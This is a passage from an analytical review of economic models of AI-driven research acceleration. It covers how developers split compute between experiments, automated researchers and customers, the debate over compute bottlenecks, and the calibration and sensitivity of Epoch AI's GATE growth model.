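Dean's shares imply an elasticity below one. During 2027, spending on automated researchers falls from 43% to 17% of spending on experiments, a 2.5-fold drop. If research work became 100 times cheaper over that period, the elasticity would be about 0.8. If it became only five times cheaper, in line with the fall in Dean's model size from ten trillion parameters to two trillion, the elasticity would be about 0.4.

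### Fixed shares in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later built a simulation that models experiments explicitly. According to its *AI Futures Model* (2025), this change alone pushed back the group's forecast for AI that outperforms the best human programmers by about a year. The new model still uses fixed percentages of compute for training, experiments and automated coders rather than calculating the split, according to a reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

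The model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5 and experiment compute to a power of 0.65, because both have diminishing returns. Doubling coding labour therefore counts as a 41% increase, and doubling experiment compute as a 57% increase. The model then combines the two using a median ρ of −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87.

Constant shares are exactly right only when the elasticity is one. With these parameters, once AI does all the coding, a 100-fold fall in the cost of coding should reduce spending on coding relative to experiments by a little over a quarter. Keeping the shares constant therefore wastes little research effort in the median case. The developers said they didn't calculate the best split because they expected it to affect the results less than other parts of the model.

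They also had trouble deciding what "best" should mean. If a developer only wants the most capable model at the end of the year, it should put all its compute into experiments first and then switch all of it to training, because a better algorithm helps only if researchers find it before the run starts. Suppose the developer spends a fraction x of the year on experiments, which improve its algorithms at a continuous rate g. The final model's effective compute is then proportional to:

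e^(gx) × (1 − x)

The best share of the year to spend on experiments is x = 1 − 1/g, where g is the natural log of the factor by which a full year of experiments would multiply algorithmic efficiency, provided g is above one. The developer should experiment for about a month if a full year would triple efficiency, and for nearly seven months if it would raise efficiency tenfold. The growth model's creators considered this schedule unnatural because a developer that releases models throughout the year has no year-end deadline.

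One of them suggested a simpler check, which is to work out how many extra experiment chips would keep progress at the same speed if automated coding lost one chip. At the best split the answer is one, and he bet that their model would give a different number.

Besides coding and experiments, the model includes research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments and learn from their results. It assumes a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times as much taste as the median one. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so it can speed up research even when experiment compute is scarce. In 38% of simulations, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. With median parameters, though, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last.

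The extent to which compute limits the speed of AI research is very uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates, with 90% confidence, that unlimited coding labour would let research run at between 2 and 201 times the normal rate.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory buys more compute per researcher, and a larger increase implies a higher elasticity. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher rises by 41% at an elasticity of 0.5 and quadruples at an elasticity of 2.

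Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula. Labour and compute are substitutes in the baseline version, but complements in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive.

The prices are also hard to measure. Some laboratories got compute through partnerships with cloud companies, perhaps not at market rates, and they pay many employees in shares that have risen greatly in value. Even a precise estimate for human researchers might not hold once there is far more AI labour.

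Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software progress could accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed. Suppose each doubling of accumulated research produces r doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then doubles the AI labour the chips can supply. If labour is the only input, progress speeds up whenever r is above one. Davidson assumed r was about 1.25 in his Full Takeoff Model.

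The need for compute to run experiments can reverse this result. If labour and experiment compute each have an exponent of one-half, doubling AI labour alone raises research effort by only 41%, and progress accelerates only if r/2 > 1. With r = 1.25, it slows down. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is below one, extra labour has less effect as labour becomes plentiful, so any acceleration eventually ends unless experiments also become cheaper.

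Ho and Whitfill raised this possibility for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The need for large training runs could be another bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithmic progress in pre-training is 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If new algorithms help mainly at large scale, inventing more of them without adding training compute achieves less than past progress suggests.

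There are several replies:

- Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute each year. If compute stopped growing, they could look for algorithms that work well in smaller runs.
- With abundant labour, a developer could turn to research that needs fewer experiments, or design each experiment to use less compute.
- The formula may underestimate large gains. Imagine a laboratory with the same chips as today's but much slower researchers, which also splits its spending evenly. At an elasticity of 0.5, replacing them with today's researchers could speed up its work at most fourfold, however slow they were. That seems too low, and if it is, the same limit may be too low for AI.

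The third reply shows that the limit depends on where the calculation starts. Today's laboratories could still be close to the limit, and may already be short of compute for experiments.

METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. When humans do this work, each 1% of speed-up takes roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. That spending covered both running the agents and their experiments, so the agents seem to have run out of ideas they could find rather than compute. This pattern comes from a single run. If it is typical, a developer would currently gain little from giving automated researchers a much larger share of its compute.

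A laboratory could measure the elasticity most directly by giving its teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When does the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In the version they compare with data, this happens if:

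(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, or the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this factor to one.

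Ten times the training compute raises capability by about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a value of 6.5 for the third factor. The product therefore exceeds one if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues take their evidence on productivity mainly from AI developers. Anthropic's staff reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the product is 0.56. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

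Other developer reports, all of them self-reported, show rapid change but are harder to convert into productivity:

- Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also says Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in a comparison of research decisions, up from 50% for its 2025 models.
- OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

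How much research speeds up when researchers produce eight times as much code depends on how much coding contributes to research and how well it can replace other work, such as thinking and planning experiments (METR, 2026). METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* puts researchers' gain at 2.83 times for almost any elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it speeds up. Producing eight times as much code in less time means that each hour of coding became more than eight times as productive, which offsets the lower value of the extra code.

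The next table applies Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to several productivity estimates. The last column uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress that they also cite, tenfold a year.

| Estimate of the productivity gain | Gain | Gain per index point | Product, algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Product, algorithms improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, low end | 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
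| METR's survey of technical workers, high end | 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| METR's conversion of code output | 2.83 times | 7% | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The product exceeds one only with both the highest productivity gain and the faster algorithmic progress. Even then, it is probably too high, because labour is only part of research effort. The last column assumes that research effort still triples each year, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that effort may now be growing faster. If internal coding took 5% of research spending, growth at that pace would reduce the return to research from 1 to about 0.7.

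The compute split enters the condition through the second factor. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer buys its research inputs at the lowest cost, the effect of capability on research effort equals:

γ × (share of R&D spending used to run AI researchers)

The constant γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of it. The exchange rates that Villalobos and Atkinson measured imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the 15% threshold, a developer would have to spend at least half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15.

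A gain of 9% per point would imply that developers use at least 29% of their compute to run AI researchers. No developer is known to spend that much, and none publishes its share. If the true share is much smaller, staff may be overestimating their gains, γ may be too low for current models, or developers may be running fewer AI researchers than would be worthwhile.

The elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments also affects how long an acceleration can last. If it is below one, automated researchers account for a smaller share of spending as they get cheaper, which weakens the feedback as the models improve. If it is above one, their share grows and the feedback strengthens.

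### Giving up revenue for research

A developer gains by moving a chip from serving customers to research if the later income from that research is worth more than the income lost now. Suppose a developer uses 50 chips to serve customers, earning $100 million a year, and another 50 for research. If it moves ten chips from customers to research for one year, it loses $20 million in income.

Research compute rises by 20%. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, research goes almost 10% faster, and the developer ends the year about five weeks ahead of schedule. If better models would triple its revenue each year, a five-week lead adds 11%, or $33 million, to the next year's revenue, which more than covers the loss. If revenue would grow by only 30% a year, the lead adds $3.3 million, and the developer needs about four years to recover the loss, even without discounting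 future revenue.

This example assumes that the lead lasts. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, if other inputs grow on a fixed schedule, a lead from one burst of research fades when the feedback product is below one, because the developer has already found the easier ideas. The lead grows when the product is above one. A developer that believes it is close to this threshold therefore has a much stronger reason to withhold compute from customers. Competitors can also shorten a lead by copying a released model's answers, which gives the developer another reason to use its best model privately for a while.

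Customers' payments help buy the chips used for research, so withholding a model from customers can speed up research done with the current stock of chips but slow the growth of that stock.

Dean's developer largely avoids this conflict because its total compute grows so quickly. Customers' share falls from 33% to 13%, but the number of chips serving them rises from about 80,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 2 million in late 2027. Dean projects that revenue will rise from $4 billion to $140 billion a year over the same period, enough to cover compute costs of $100 billion in 2027. If total compute grew more slowly, the same shift towards research could reduce the number of chips serving customers, and the developer would need higher prices or outside money to pay for its compute.

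## How far do the simulated results depend on their assumptions?

Simulations of the compute split need dozens of numbers, many of which nobody has measured directly. Modellers fill the gaps by calibration, which means choosing values that make the model match known facts. They can then do a sensitivity analysis, changing the values to see how much the results change. This tests the numbers but not the equations, so even a result that barely changes can be wrong if the equations are wrong.

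### Calibration

*GATE* takes some values from published estimates and solves backwards for others. For software research, it uses this equation:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

S is the efficiency already reached, φ measures how much harder progress becomes as S rises, and λ measures how much extra spending helps. The best data on λ, from the chess program Stockfish, suggested 0.4 for researchers' labour. *GATE* multiplies this by 0.35 to convert labour into money, which gives 0.14. It assumes that efficiency was growing by 70% a year at the start of 2025 on spending of $5 billion, so the constant θ must be 0.7 × (5 × 10^9)^(−0.14), or 0.0307. Because θ is set to reproduce that growth rate whatever the other values are, the simulation's starting growth rate is not evidence that those values are right.

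The paper's tables and text disagree on several defaults:

| Input | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum software efficiency (2025 = 1) | 10^4 | 10^5 |
| Yearly spending on software research | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Returns to software research (λ) | 0.0625 | 0.14 |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The correct values in the second and third rows are $5 billion and 0.14, because they give θ = 0.0307 and the alternatives do not. The difference in the FLOP gap changes the compute at which takeoff starts by only a factor of two.

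The paper's maximum for software efficiency is close to a guess, since the arguments for it suggest anything from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. The choice of maximum has little effect at first. Once algorithms are 100 times as efficient as in 2025, constant spending would improve them by 8% a year with a maximum of 10^4 and by 10% with 10^5. Most of the slowdown from 70% comes from φ, though another factor in the equation also slows progress as efficiency approaches the maximum.

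### Inputs that change the date

The table changes one input at a time across its permitted range and shows when AI could do half of all tasks with as much extra inference as the model allows. In every case, the largest training run is assumed to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, the trend that *GATE* uses for the coming decade. With the default values, AI reaches the halfway point ten years after the start of 2025.

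| Input | Default | Range | Years at the low end | Years at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for full automation (FLOP) | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 | 5 | 16 |
| Exchange rate | 2 | 1 to 4 | 5 | 12.5 |
| FLOP gap fraction | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 12 | 7 |
| Largest increase in inference | 10^5 | 10^3 to 10^7 | 12 | 8 |
| Largest training run in early 2025 (FLOP) | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | 10.5 | 9 |

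The compute needed for full automation matters most, and its evidence is among the weakest because it comes from Cotra's biological anchors.

The exchange rate matters almost as much. Most of the measured rates are below 2. Token counts for reasoning models imply a rate of about 0.7 after allowing for model size, which is outside the permitted range. A lower rate makes extra inference a better substitute for training and reduces the least-cost training share, from two-thirds at a rate of 2 to half at a rate of 1. However, the table's figure of five years is too low, because at a rate of 1 the default cap lets inference replace five orders of magnitude of training. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combined techniques to replace only two or three on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

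The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings for a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Lowering the FLOP gap fraction to 0.4 delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. Even when they set the requirement for full automation to its highest permitted value, world output was growing by 10% a year in 2030. They objected that such a model should allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

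### Inputs that change the pace of growth

The other main inputs affect how fast compute accumulates and how much output it adds. Adjustment costs have a large effect on the speed of accumulation. If the planner spends $20 trillion on chips in the first year, the new chips provide about 5 times as much compute as the existing stock at the default settings, 17 times as much with the lowest permitted adjustment costs, and 1.8 times as much with the highest.

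The results depend less on the returns to research, λ, when λ is near its default of 0.14. At that value, spending 100 times as much on software research almost doubles the rate of progress. At the bottom of the range, 0.0625, it raises the rate by a third. At the top, where λ is 1, it raises the rate 100-fold, and progress soon reaches the assumed maximum.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks determines how much output grows for a given amount of automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report Epoch AI's results from varying the settings. With the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI to be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. They had expected the tasks still left to humans to hold output back more.

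The production function explains such numbers. The next table gives the maximum rise in output as AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to 30%, with unlimited AI labour on those tasks and no extra ordinary capital. The growth rates assume this takes two years.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if people move to other tasks | Yearly growth | Rise in output if they can't move | Yearly growth |
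|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 167% | 63% | 126% | 50% |
| 0.61 (default) | 51% | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.17 | 22% | 10% | 3% | 2% |

If the same change took ten years, yearly growth at the default elasticity would be only about 4%. AI's ability to do 30% of tasks therefore produces rapid growth only if the planner also builds up compute quickly.

Potlogea and Ho write that much stronger bottlenecks between tasks usually don't prevent an acceleration. This seems to depend on people changing jobs, because in the table almost all of the gain disappears when the elasticity is lowest and people can't move between tasks.

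In the default simulation, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand, both before and after studying the model.

### Research spillovers and uncertainty

To make the results less extreme, Potlogea and Ho turned on the optional settings for research spillovers, uncertainty about automation, and preventing people from moving between tasks, but kept the default elasticity. Output then grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still passed 30% a year around full automation.

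Early investment also stayed far above its actual level. The research setting alone barely changed the planner's initial spending on AI. That spending fell from 24% of world output to about 15% when the planner also faced uncertainty, with a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks.

The research setting has so little effect partly because it divides research spending by a constant, 8 by default, before the result is raised to the power λ. With λ at 0.14, this lowers both the progress that the planner expects and the expected gain from the last dollar of research by only 25%. (*GATE*'s printed formula for this gain leaves out a division by the constant and, taken literally, would make the gain six times as large.) The setting doesn't affect spending on chips.

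Even the larger fall in investment has a limited effect on compute, because rapid expansion is so expensive in the model. If all the investment went to chips, cutting it from 24% to 15% of world output would reduce the compute added in the first year by only 12%.

The uncertainty setting changes only the planner's beliefs about what AI can do. Every simulation still uses an automation function that reaches 100%, and the planner discovers this as it trains larger models. The test therefore shows that cautious investors would delay rapid growth in this model, but it doesn't cover the case where automation stops at 30% of tasks.

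### Starting values and later data

*GATE* begins in 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra. Later that year, xAI's Grok 4 used about ten times as much compute, so the largest known run grew faster than the trend of about threefold a year. The model's planner would have chosen far faster growth, and could have increased the largest run about 200-fold in a year by using nearly all of the starting compute stock for training.

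Raising this starting value has the odd side effect of raising the level at which automation takes off, because the FLOP gap is a fraction of the distance from the first run to full automation. Replacing Gemini Ultra with Grok 4 moves that level from 10^30.6 to 10^31.1 FLOP. The developer then has ten times the training compute but is only 2.8 times closer to takeoff. A FLOP gap fixed in orders of magnitude, like Davidson's, would avoid this.

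The starting investment of $200 billion a year, based on major AI firms' spending of about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, fits later data better. By the earlier estimate from Epoch AI's data, the chips added worldwide in 2025 would have cost $270 billion to $410 billion at $30,000 each. The comparison is rough because the chip estimate leaves out buildings. The investment that the model's planner chooses for 2025 fits the data badly. Potlogea and Ho put it at $25 trillion, about 60 to 90 times the estimated cost of those chips, while Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* gives nearly $20 trillion.

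The model's starting values for compute and software research spending also look too low. If the world's AI chips multiplied 3.3-fold in 2025, there were roughly 4 to 5 million H100 equivalents at the start of that year. Running at a third of their peak rate, those chips would have supplied 4 to 5 times the model's initial 10^28 FLOP a year. The starting value for software research is $5 billion, which covers only the salaries of an assumed 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. If the true worldwide total was $50 billion, θ would have to be smaller, and any later level of spending would produce 28% less progress than the model assumes.

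### The calibration of Davidson's model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shares some of these inputs, so agreement between the two simulations is weaker evidence than it seems. Both use a FLOP gap and base the compute required for full automation largely on Cotra's anchors. Lowering that requirement by about five orders of magnitude made Davidson's median date a decade earlier.

The same evidence on research also leads to different assumptions in different models. Davidson estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022 that each doubling of cumulative research leads to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. *GATE* starts from his estimate but multiplies the return by 0.35 to convert from labour to money. In the long run, and far from any maximum, each doubling of hardware research spending therefore gives only 1.8 doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, the conversion lowers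 the return from 1.25 to 0.44. Both conversions are guesses about how easily money buys more research, and they matter most in simulations where research spending grows quickly.

Davidson's 10,000 random draws cover uncertainty about the model's inputs better than changing one input at a time, but every draw uses the same equations and investment rules. Developers have since expanded training much earlier, relative to AI's income, than those rules imply. The reviewer of his draft also thought the FLOP gap might be too narrow.

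### Robots, data and new technology

Critics disagree about whether *GATE* overestimates or underestimates AI's economic effects. Greenblatt credits it with covering considerations that Davidson's original model and some simpler models omit. The next table lists *GATE*'s main omissions and the likely effect of including each one.

| Omission | Likely effect on simulated growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
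| Robots | Slower | Physical tasks need equipment as well as compute |
| Training data | Slower | Developers may run short before they run out of compute |
| Regulation and slow adoption | Slower | Firms may not use AI on every task it can do |
| Technology other than AI | Faster | AI could improve factories, medicines and materials |
| AI research that needs little economic growth | Faster | Better algorithms could speed up the next round of research |
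| New tasks for people | Uncertain | New work can add output but may also be hard to automate |

Robots are probably the most important omission for the next few years. Benzell suggests that about a quarter of work can be done remotely, and argues that nobody could automate the remaining physical work by 2027. By the model's formula, raising the automated share of tasks from a tenth to a quarter could increase output by at most 35% without more ordinary capital. That would still be a large gain, but growth would then slow until robots were available. Epoch AI replies in *GATE* that treating physical work separately would be highly speculative, because there are no good measurements of its value or of the cost of robots.

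The paper suggests adding data to the model as a separate input. Tasks that require physical experiments are the most likely to be affected, since collecting each example takes time and money.

The missing technology has the opposite effect. Fradkin gives the example of a warehouse that uses AI to schedule its heating and cooling. The building becomes more productive without AI replacing a worker, but the model holds all such productivity constant. Epoch AI left this growth out partly because, at many settings, it would make output rise towards infinity in a finite time, which the model's optimisation method can't handle.

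Some AI researchers want the model to include a faster feedback loop from software alone. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model can't produce the usual version of this loop, in which AI improves rapidly while the economy barely changes. In their simulations, software efficiency can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grows by more than 1,000% a year.

*On Not Feeling the AGI* objects most strongly that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social barriers, which would decide what happens if there is no takeoff. Users can imitate a few policies by capping training runs or taxing hardware, and Epoch AI says it may add limits on automating occupations such as lawyers and judges. *Explosive growth from AI automation* includes regulation among nine arguments against very rapid growth and treats none of them as decisive. Potlogea and Ho also worry that a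 modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks may be forcing the result towards a preferred answer. The same worry applies to assuming that enough compute will automate any task.

### One planner and one elasticity

The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, thinks that holding the elasticity of substitution fixed could change the model's main predictions. AI that helps experienced staff today might later supervise or replace them, so the same technology can first raise the value of human work and then lower it. Benzell makes the related objection that the model uses one elasticity for every pair of tasks, even trimming hedges and driving buses, although a few hard-to-replace tasks may limit output most. He therefore advises users to choose a low value. The paper acknowledges that using a single value is a simplification.

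Golub also asked why a larger model should need less inference, when large models usually use more compute per token. The paper's answer is that a model with enough training can do a hard task without lengthy extra computation. The GPQA Diamond results partly support this, because models with ten times the training compute needed far fewer tokens to reach the same score. But after allowing for the higher compute per token, the saving is much smaller than the hundredfold reduction that the default exchange rate implies.

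Replacing competing firms with a planner matters less if markets are complete enough, according to Golub, because such markets would produce the planner's result apart from the effects of research spillovers. Real developers also duplicate each other's training, which Benzell proposes to represent by dividing training compute by five. That is a reduction of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about 17 months of growth at the rate used above. Competition can also push investment above the planner's level if firms race for a monopoly. Golub doubts that developers necessarily invest too little, since AI research may create dangers that they don't bear themselves.

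None of this fully explains why the planner immediately spends a fifth or more of world output on AI. Potlogea and Ho point out that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their tasks sooner could justify enormous spending. They suggest that real investors may also spend less because they expect regulation or high taxes, or are unsure about robots, but they can't identify the main cause. They take the gap between the planner's spending and real investment as some evidence that current investment is too low.

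Another possible cause is the planner's willingness to save. Benzell would prefer to let users set the saving rate directly, because the model derives it from the preferences of one imaginary household. In reality, automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share, and governments can change national saving by running deficits.

The planner's decisions depend on η, the constant that sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. *GATE* sets it to 1.45 by default but allows values from 1 to 6. At the default, the welfare gain from a year with ten times today's consumption is six times the loss from a year with a 20% cut. The gain is only 1.8 times the loss when η is 3, and half the loss when η is 6. In the earlier example, the planner accepted a 20% cut for 15 years to bring a tenfold rise forward by four years, but it would refuse if η were 3.
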